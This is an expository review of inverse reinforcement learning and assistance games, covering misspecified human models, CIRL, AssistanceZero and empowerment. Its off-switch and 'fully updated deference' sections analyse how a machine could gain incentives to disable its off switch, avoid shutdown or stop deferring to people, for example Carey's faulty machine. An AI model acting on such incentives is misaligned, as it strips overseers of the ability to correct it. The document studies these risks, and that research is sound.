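An observer can have the right model of a person's errors and still be wrong about her situation. The researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans listed three things an observer might misread: the actions available to her, the information she has, and her long-term plans.

If the observer wrongly thinks that a person could have done something, it will infer that she had a reason not to. For example, a robot that doesn't know the lift is broken may conclude that someone who takes the stairs loves climbing them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found in 2020 that mistakes about a person's options can be catastrophic for the inference, according to Skalse and Abate. Deciding what counts as an action is also difficult. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels this as an action treats it as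 evidence of what the pilot values, and inverse reinforcement learning cannot check the label because it has no data on the mental process behind the blow.

False beliefs and forgetting can also mislead an observer about someone's preferences. If a woman walks to a café that has already closed and then walks home, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. If a man keeps forgetting his passwords and resetting them, the observer may infer that he wants to reset them.

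Long-term plans are hard to infer because most of their steps look unrewarding. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that has her goal right but is wrong about how she pursues it on two days is correct on only 98. Choosing between the models by accuracy would therefore favor the first, even though it is completely wrong about what she wants.

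Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge the objection that someone who studies for an exam differs in many small ways from someone who reads textbooks for pleasure, so an observer who has identified the right goal should predict those details better. They reply that models of the underlying mechanism don't always predict better. For many years, programs that predicted the next word from the last few words did better than programs that used grammatical structure.

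The available data may also be unsuitable for inferring plans. Companies tend to have short records of many people rather than long records of a few. If two people do different things on the same day, they may have different goals, or they may be at different stages of the same plan. Similarly, if support for a politician rises by 2 points between two polls of different people, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away from her.

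Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman called Alice who has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never, since waiting gains her nothing. Alice instead discounts *hyperbolically*, which means that she gives extra weight to what happens right now. Suppose that she divides anything $t$ days away by $1 + t$, that a day of writing is worth $-1$ to her, and that finishing brings 2.5 on the following day. The paper is worth the trouble, but this is how her options look each morning:

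$$\text{write today: } -1 + \frac{2.5}{2} = 0.25 \qquad\qquad \text{write tomorrow: } -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2.5}{3} \approx 0.33$$

So she plans to write tomorrow, and she makes the same plan every day until there is no tomorrow left.

In the simulation, an observer that assumed rational choice with random errors was very confident after six days that Alice didn't care about the paper. When she finished it on day nine, this observer concluded that her choices had been mostly noise and returned to roughly its initial estimate. An observer that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care. A suitable model of error helped here, but Steinhardt and Evans knew which bias to include because they had given it to Alice.

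### How much a wrong model can cost

No observer will ever have a perfect model of a person. Skalse and Abate write that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. It therefore matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences, and the theoretical results on this are mixed.

In their first study, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate asked when an observer with a wrong model of the person's choices would still learn a reward function with the correct optimal policies. An observer who assumes perfect choice has no such guarantee if that model is wrong in any way. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice has the guarantee as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one more often than any other, even if her mistakes don't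 follow the Boltzmann formula. If only $\beta$ is wrong, the observer still ranks all policies correctly. The maximum causal entropy model is more robust to errors than the perfect-choice model but less robust than the Boltzmann model.

The condition on the best action excludes many important mistakes. The woman with the alarm takes the worse action every morning, and Alice takes it on eight days out of nine. In such cases the Boltzmann observer treats the habit as a preference.

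All three models also need the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how wrong the observer's inferred reward function could be. Their scale runs from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way, to 1. They proved that if the observer has either the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large.

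The two rooms show how such a tiny mistake could matter. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.9 and gets 1 for each step in room A and nothing in room B, so she stays in A. An observer who thinks that her discount factor is 0.89 could add an imaginary deal to her reward function: entering B takes away 890, each further step there pays 110, and leaving pays 1,000. For someone with a discount factor of 0.89, the later payments are worth exactly what it takes to enter:

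$$0.89 \times \frac{110}{1 - 0.89} = 890$$

The deal is a shaping bonus, so it doesn't change any of this observer's predictions, and the observer can't rule it out. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the payments are worth 990. A robot planning with this reward function and the correct discount factor would move her to B for a supposed gain of 91, when she would really lose 9.

This is a worst case, and the observer has no particular reason to choose such a strange reward function. Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards, for instance, would count against it. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, but the designer would have to be sure that the true one wasn't excluded.

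They also proved that slight errors in the observed choice frequencies can lead to almost the largest possible error in the reward function. An error that large on their scale can matter little in practice, because the scale ignores how strong the preferences are. Suppose one person chooses coffee 50.1% of the time and another chooses it 49.9% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, and a small error in the frequencies is enough to mistake one person for the other. But neither cares much which drink she gets, so serving the wrong one does little harm.

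Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too found that small errors in the model can have very large effects when someone picks the errors to do the most damage, but they also identified assumptions under which the error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model. Under those assumptions, a more accurate model of human psychology reliably lowers the worst possible error in the reward function. They checked their results in control tasks with simulated and human data.

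Skalse and Abate dispute the assumptions Hong and colleagues make. Hong and colleagues suppose that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. Many of their results also require strong log-concavity, which means that the fit gets worse quickly in every direction away from that function, but Hong and colleagues don't establish how often this condition holds. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by the distance between the numbers in the two reward functions. By that measure, a reward of 0.01 for coffee is very close to a reward of $-0.01$, although the two lead to opposite actions.

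The disagreement is about how much the designer may assume before seeing any data. If many very different reward functions fit the behaviour, a small error can lead the observer to infer a very different one. If the designer has good reason to consider only a narrow range of reward functions, the damage may be limited. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) partly support this more hopeful view. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice greatly harmed the inference, but a model with the right type of bias often did much better, even when the strength of the bias was wrong.

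### Watching someone who is still learning

People grow out of some mistakes. A newcomer to a town tries several cafés before settling on one, and an observer who treats her first visits as settled choices will misjudge her taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies what an observer can infer about someone like her from seeing which cafés she visits but not how much she enjoys them.

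They measured her progress by her regret, now added up over time. After $T$ mornings, it is the difference between what she would have got by always going to the best café and what she did get:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t)$$

If the best café is worth 1 per visit and she has collected a total of 90 after 100 mornings, her regret is 10, or 0.1 per morning. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero. Her total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of mornings. If it is 100 after 10,000 mornings, the average has fallen to 0.01.

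An observer who knows only that she is a no-regret learner can find her best option by predicting each day that the café she visited yesterday is the best one. These predictions repeat her choices one day late, so if rewards are between 0 and 1, their total regret is at most 1 more than hers. When there are many situations, the observer remembers her last action in each, and the extra regret is at most the number of situations.

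Suppose a person goes to the same café every morning. Her regret is zero whether the other cafés are worthless or just as good as the one she chooses. The observer can't tell which is true, so its estimate of the reward function may be wrong by the same amount every morning, forever. A perfect decision maker's behaviour leaves the same ambiguity, and observing her while she is still learning doesn't necessarily remove it.

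Abdel Sadek and colleagues also considered a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule from the start. She applies it to her current estimates of each café's value, which gradually become accurate. Because she still sometimes visits the worse cafés, the observer can count her visits and apply the rule backwards. If she makes 70% of her visits to the first café, 20% to the second and 10% to the third, then at $\beta = 1$ the first is worth about 1.25 more to her than the second, and the second 0.69 more than the third. Her early visits distort these figures, but the distortion shrinks as the record grows.

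The average error of this method provably shrinks towards zero, both for a single repeated choice and for many situations. The observer has to know $\beta$, and the person being observed has to have tried every option. The observer also needs a fixed total for the values of the options in each situation, because the person's choices reveal only the differences between those values. When there are many situations, the method recovers the long-run values of the person's actions, not the immediate rewards.

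An observer of the no-regret learner can find the best action, but can't in general recover the reward function or how often a Boltzmann-rational person with that reward function would choose each option. If the learner instead approaches Boltzmann choice, the observer can recover the values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the observer could also learn this learner's choice frequencies at a particular rate. They proved that the observer could find the best action if this conjecture holds, but they have not proved the conjecture.

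Both results apply only to mistakes that fade over time. A no-regret learner eventually does almost as well as possible, and the Boltzmann learner's estimates become exact. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the second assumption is unrealistic for people with limited mental capacity. Neither result covers someone who has silenced her alarm every morning for ten years, and the simple rule would imply that staying in bed is best for her.

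People who are uncertain can also reveal more about their preferences through their choices, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit Cassidy Laidlaw and Russell with showing in 2021. For example, suppose carrying an umbrella bothers someone by 1 unit, and getting wet bothers her more. If she always knew whether it would rain, she would take the umbrella on exactly the wet days, so her choices wouldn't reveal whether getting wet was 2 or 50 times as bad as carrying it. But if she relies on a forecast and starts taking the umbrella when the chance of rain reaches 20%, then getting wet must be 5 times as bad, because $0.2 \times 5 = 1$.

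To infer someone's preferences from her use of an umbrella, an observer has to know what she believes about the weather. If she starts carrying one when the forecast chance of rain reaches 20%, and she takes the forecast at face value, then getting wet is 5 times as bad to her as carrying the umbrella. If she treats a 20% forecast as a 40% chance of rain, getting wet is only 2.5 times as bad, yet she uses the umbrella on the same days.

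## When the person knows that the machine is learning

Standard IRL assumes that a person acts as if alone, but someone who acts that way may show the machine little of what it needs to know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2016 that a person and a robot would do better to work on the problem together. For example, while its owner teaches it to make coffee, the robot can ask what the button with the steam symbol is for and try making coffee itself, "even if the first results are undrinkable".

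Their alternative was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell's group now calls an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both their actions and a quantity $\theta$ that describes what the person cares about. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$, which the person also knows. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

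The shared reward keeps the robot from competing with the owner for coffee. It also gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither is written into the rules.

Games with hidden information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Here the only hidden information is $\theta$, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a list of what to do for each possible $\theta$. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one decision maker who can't see the whole state. A kitchen with 100 states and 10 possible preferences becomes a POMDP with 1,000 hidden states. The robot can therefore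 discard the history of the game and keep only its current probabilities for $\theta$.

The result is still hard to use. If the person has 5 actions and 10 possible preferences, the coordinator has to choose among $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, lists at every step. The solution also assumes that the two players can agree on a plan in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality".

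### Why it pays to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to prove that a person who acts as if alone can get a worse result than one who teaches the robot. The person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1 - \theta$, and the robot initially treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally probable. She first makes two items, either two of the same kind or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

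Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is better for her than making two staples whenever

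$$1 + 50 > (2 + 90)(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta > \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.45$$

By symmetry, she should make one of each for any $\theta$ up to about 0.55. If she acted as though she were alone, she would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

If a person acts as if she were alone, the robot's best response is to use IRL. But when the robot uses IRL, she can sometimes do better by acting differently. The paper concludes that designers should expect experienced users to violate IRL's assumption that they act as if alone.

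To test teaching on a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid. During the first half of each run, a program playing the person steered the robot, which learned a reward function by maximum entropy IRL. The robot then started again from a random square and acted alone. The reward in each square was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. One version of the program steered to the most rewarding area and stayed there. The other chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

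$$\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ lists the feature totals along the path, $\phi_\theta$ lists the totals that the robot would expect from someone with her true reward function, and $\eta$ sets how much reward to give up for the sake of teaching. In their illustration, this version visited both areas of high reward.

Across 500 random reward functions, teaching reduced the robot's regret, the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and the difference between the paths that the two reward functions predict (each with $p < 0.0001$). Regret was lowest when the robot assumed that the person was moderately reliable. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from it, and if the robot assumes perfect behaviour, many reward functions predict the same path. However, no people took part, and the teaching program was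 designed around the robot's learning method.

Real people may not know how the robot interprets their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should infer from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done with other goals. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, examined a person who is still learning which of several options is best and tells a robot which to try. If she uses her choices purely as a code, the pair can learn as well as possible, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes them differently. In simulations of the same problem, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found that a robot that ignored that the person was still learning could do worse than no robot.

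### The off switch

A person who switches a machine off also gives it evidence about what she wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that serves a person's reward function has a reason to let her switch it off. The machine is considering an action worth $U$ to her, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the machine off.

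In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between $-40$ and $60$ to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, the user accepts in the 60% of cases where the booking is good for her, and those bookings are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$.

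For a person who always chooses correctly, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine thinks that the action might help her and might also harm her, even if it is nearly sure that the action is good.

The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. In the table, booking at once is always worth 10 on average, but the range of possible values narrows. The last column shows the highest constant error rate she could have before the assistant would do better not to ask.

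| Possible values of the booking | Value of asking | Advantage of asking | Error rate that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 31% |
| −20 to 40 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 20% |
| −5 to 25 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 4% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the Boltzmann rule for the person's errors instead of a constant rate. If the machine's beliefs about $U$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

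$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the machine's own best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely her decision follows her interests. The second is what her overruling would lose on average if it had nothing to do with $U$, as when lightning cuts the power.

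Sometimes the machine should not defer. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Making the machine as uncertain as possible is also not a good way to secure deference, because a machine that knows too little about the person's preferences can't pick out actions worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the machine had more actions to choose from.

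The model also assumes that the person can judge the proposal. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when each side sees only part of the situation, the machine may have an incentive to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the assistant may know that tomorrow's meeting is in the expensive hotel, while she sees only the price. If it can't tell her, letting her decide may lead to the worse result.

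### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the machine learns about the person's preferences only from whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a machine with other sources of information about those preferences might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The essay *Problem of fully updated deference*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's school of thought, turns this into a general objection.

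Suppose the hotel assistant could work out from its user's old messages exactly what the booking is worth to her. Deciding for itself would be worth 18. If she chooses wrongly one time in ten, asking her is worth only 15.4, so the assistant does better not to ask. This is good for her if its estimate is right, but if the estimate is wrong, she has lost her chance to correct it. A machine that expects to reach this point also has a reason to avoid being switched off earlier, so that it can finish learning and then act.

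The essay argues that any uncertainty that remains after the machine has seen all the evidence it can get doesn't help, because the machine will act on the average of the remaining possibilities as if that average were a fixed goal. Making people's behaviour uninformative doesn't help either, because the machine would then have no reason to treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to ask, but it couldn't learn from any answer about colours that people don't want the paperclips.

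Carey (2017) gives a numerical example of this kind in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the machine calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. When $\theta$ is 1, the risky action is worth $-50$ to the person, but the faulty machine values it at 54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever she orders, because it calculates that this action is better for either value of $\theta$. The sign error occurs together with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases, which contributes $-2.5$ to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no strategy of hers can make the average positive.

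Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine can correctly infer $\theta$ from her command and still carry on. If programmers force it to obey the switch, she can always order the safe action and press the switch whenever the machine disobeys. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the machine will avoid situations in which the switch works if it can.

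Programmers could reward the machine for shutting down, but then it may shut itself down even when nothing is wrong. They could instead set that reward equal to what the machine expected to receive by continuing. Even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, would then be enough to make the machine avoid it.

Carey's worked cases all involve the sign error, but he notes that a wrong prior causes the same trouble. The earlier theorems require the machine to start with a correct prior and update it correctly, which Carey's machines don't do. Russell's 2019 slides, published by the Future of Life Institute, present it as a theorem that the robot in the off-switch game is "provably beneficial". The theorem is valid, but it doesn't apply to a machine whose designers got its assumptions wrong, which is when people would most need the switch.

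One reply, from *The Off-Switch Game*, is that even a machine that knew a person's preferences exactly could lack facts that she has. If she has heard that the hotel flooded last night and the assistant hasn't, it should still let her cancel. This gives the machine a reason to defer to her after it has learned her preferences, but the reason weakens as its knowledge of the world overtakes hers.

*Problem of fully updated deference* concedes that a machine with the right prior could safely learn and act without deferring, which would largely remove the problem. Both sides therefore accept that deference fades as certainty grows. They disagree about whether anyone can write a prior that leads to the right answer. Hadfield-Menell later showed that if the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about, the machine can keep making mistakes indefinitely. This supports the critics on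 this point, since nobody knows how to list everything people care about.

Carey's remedy is to make shutdown depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers can verify. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach. It gives the machine a small set of separate objectives and proves that these are enough to make it accept correction in an adapted version of the off-switch game with partial information. The machine's deference then comes from objectives the designer chose for that purpose and no longer has to come from uncertainty about what people want.

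### Building houses together

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

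PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program then simulates possible sequences of moves, scores them using these predictions, and trains the network to favour the moves that turn out best. The method adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the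 best version of PPO built 7%.

The assistant also needs a model of the person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared several models with their behavior. A model that chose roughly by the Boltzmann rule predicted people's actions poorly and worked much too fast, finishing 99% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. A model that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but finished 41%, because its small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which finished 75%.

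They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict what a person building a house would do next, much as a code-completion program predicts the next line. The other received further training to copy an expert human helper, which is the first stage of training many chatbots. The table shows the results with a simulated person.

| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
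|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the assistant that copied an expert, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the assistant that copied an expert 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and a participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

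This is good evidence that an assistance game can work on a large problem with real people, but the task left out the hardest parts of learning preferences. Each participant had a complete plan on the screen, so there was one correct answer and nobody had to work out what they wanted. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same kind of collection as the training houses, so its prior was roughly right, unlike the priors in Carey's argument. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

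One proposal is to apply the method to chatbots, treating each message as an action and the user's task as the hidden goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) sets up a game of this kind between a user and an assistant to decide when the assistant should ask a question. The reward is progress on what the user wants minus a penalty for both sides' actions, so a question is worth asking only if the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the penalty for asking. In the experiments, a language model plays the user, and the assistant is deliberately given an inaccurate model of that user.

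### Helping without inferring the goal

A machine might also help someone without working out what she wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) proposes that the machine should increase her ability to control her surroundings, or *empowerment*. For example, a robot might move a box away from the kitchen cupboards without knowing whether she was going to make coffee or tea.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures empowerment by how much her present action $a^H$ reveals about a later state $s^+$:

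$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

Suppose she is in room A and tries the door to room B half the time. If the door is locked, she ends up in A whatever she does, and the measure is 0. If it is unlocked, the measure is one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. But the measure depends on what she actually does. If she always tries the door, her action reveals nothing new and the measure is 0 whether the door is locked or not, so the method works only if her choices vary.

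The paper proves that greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for her average reward if she follows the Boltzmann rule, cares enough about the distant future, can reach every state and has goals spread evenly over all of them. The last condition is unrealistic, because most people would not want their kitchen to be in most of its possible states.

In all three kitchens tested in the cooking game Overcooked, an assistant trained this way scored higher than one that inferred a reward function. In the most cramped kitchen, it scored 91 and the other scored 39. But an assistant that acted at random scored 69 there, so the comparison mainly shows that this particular method of reward inference worked badly. The cook was simulated, and the paper acknowledges that it did not test real people.

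Keeping someone's options open can also conflict with what they want. The paper's example is a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that aimed only to keep the family's options open would have a reason to hinder that decision.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants. Their assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. To train it, they used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was in programs that people had written. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. This required no user ratings and no estimate of what any programmer was trying to achieve.

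In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Stopping at a decision leaves the programmer in control, but an assistant that doesn't know her goal can't warn her that she is about to choose badly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can also empower its user at the expense of a bystander who shares the user's surroundings.

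## Tests on people's choices, in experiments and in everyday records

Researchers can't observe a person's true reward function directly, so they check IRL's inferences from choices in several other ways. Some ask whether other people would draw the same conclusions from the same choices. Some replace the person with a program whose reward function they wrote. Others predict what the person does next, or ask her what she wants. These checks measure different things, so a method can do well on one and fail another.

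### Sweets and electric shocks

Russell replied to the critics that people work out each other's preferences every day. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people do this by a calculation like the one in IRL. In the paper's example, Alice orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant, but if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie.

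Their model gives each item a value, adds up the values in each option, and assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann rule. It then infers the items' values from the choice. Suppose every item is worth either 1 or 2 to Alice, with a 40% chance of 2, and we want to know how much she likes item X. The table follows a worked example from the paper.

| What Alice chose | What she turned down | Chance that X is worth 2 to her |
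|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 40% |
| X and A | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X | A, B | 56% |

The first choice gives no information about X, because she would have got X either way. The last choice is the most informative, because she gave up two alternatives to get X alone.

In the main experiment, 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University each ranked 47 cards, each showing a choice that somebody had supposedly made. For 43 of the students the items were sweets, and they ranked the cards by how strongly the choices suggested a liking for sweet X. For the other 42 the items were electric shocks, and they ranked the cards by how strongly the choices suggested a tolerance for shock X. The rank correlation between the model's ranking and the average student's, where 1 means the same order, was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks.

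Both halves of the calculation mattered. A version that used only the probability of the choice if X were the favourite had a correlation of −0.51 for sweets. It did not account for choices that are probable whatever the person likes, such as taking the only bag on offer.

Psychologists had earlier explained such judgements by rules of thumb, for example that a choice tells us more when the person passed up more options. Jern and colleagues built a rival model from ten such features and fitted it to the students' rankings. For sweets, the rival could not match the original model, which they had not fitted. For shocks, the rival needed only two features to beat the original model, but it did worse on choices held back from the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.69 against 0.90. A single feature described 21 of the 39 students in the shock group better than the original model did, so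 many people seem to use a shortcut when the options are unpleasant.

A second experiment, with 160 people online, included a case where two rules of thumb conflict. Lee takes a bag containing sweet X and one other sweet, and turns down two other bags of two. Rachel takes a bag containing only X and turns down two other bags of one. Lee gave up more sweets, which suggests that he likes X more, but Rachel's bag contained nothing else that could explain her choice. The calculation slightly favours Rachel as the one who likes X more, and so did the 20 people who judged this pair.

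In a third experiment, 30 people compared choices that would be equally informative if everyone always picked their favourite. For example, picking X over A several times would then reveal no more than picking it once. The participants thought the repeated choice was stronger evidence, so they evidently expect other people to choose with some randomness.

The experiments support Russell's claim that people reason backwards from choices to preferences. They can't show that people infer preferences correctly, because Lee and Rachel are fictional and have no real preferences to compare the answers with. The participants also knew exactly which options each person had, which is one of the hardest things to work out when watching someone in real life.

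### Doughnuts on the way to lunch

The choices in those experiments left little room for temptation or ignorance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built both into the observer's model. Their observer watches someone walk through a small town to lunch and jointly infers what she likes, what she believes about the shops, how strongly she favours the present, whether she foresees her own temptation, and how random her choices are.

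A town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. A walker takes the shortest route to the café but stops at the doughnut shop just before it. Her behaviour doesn't fit a consistent plan to reach either place, since she never gets to the café and the other doughnut branch was closer to where she started. It makes sense if she discounts hyperbolically, giving extra weight to immediate rewards.

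Suppose the doughnut gives her 6 when she arrives and takes away 4 one step later, while the café gives her 1 on arrival and 4 one step later. In total the café is better, by 5 to 2. She divides anything $d$ steps away by $1 + d$. At the start, the doughnut shop is 5 steps away and the café 7:

$$\text{doughnut: } \frac{6}{6} - \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.43 \qquad\qquad \text{café: } \frac{1}{8} + \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.57$$

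So she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café still 2 steps away, the order has changed:

$$\text{doughnut: } \frac{6}{1} - \frac{4}{2} = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{café: } \frac{1}{3} + \frac{4}{4} \approx 1.33$$

A walker with the same tastes who anticipates this takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. An observer who allows only for random error has to treat the detour as a mistake, and the first walker's lunch as a sign that the first walker likes doughnuts best.

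Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her choose the café on two earlier days. They rated several explanations of her route, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation when she took the direct route and to avoiding temptation when she took the long one.

In the second experiment, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the direct route and 40 for the long one. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For example, the walker on the long route might have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. A single walk can fit several explanations, and the model's top three were the same as the participants'. The model also ranked temptation lower.

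In the third experiment, the most interesting for IRL, fifty people saw three walks, two of which ended at a doughnut shop and one at the café. Counting the visits suggests that the walker prefers doughnuts, but the model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of the participants also thought she did. The paper calls this a majority, but it is only 27 people. The reported margin of error, 7 points either way, includes an even split, and the usual margin for a sample of 50 would be about 14 points. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply count choices, since about half of them thought she preferred the place she had visited less often.

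Agreement with human judges is a limited test of whether a machine has learned what people want, because the judges could all be making the same mistake, such as assuming that everyone finds doughnuts tempting. Evans and colleagues named finding an alternative to human judgement as one of two priorities for later work. They had also picked the biases in advance and drawn maps on which those biases would matter.

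### Learning the mistakes from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Her mistake is the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long things take. An observer who attributes the delay to hyperbolic discounting instead may conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

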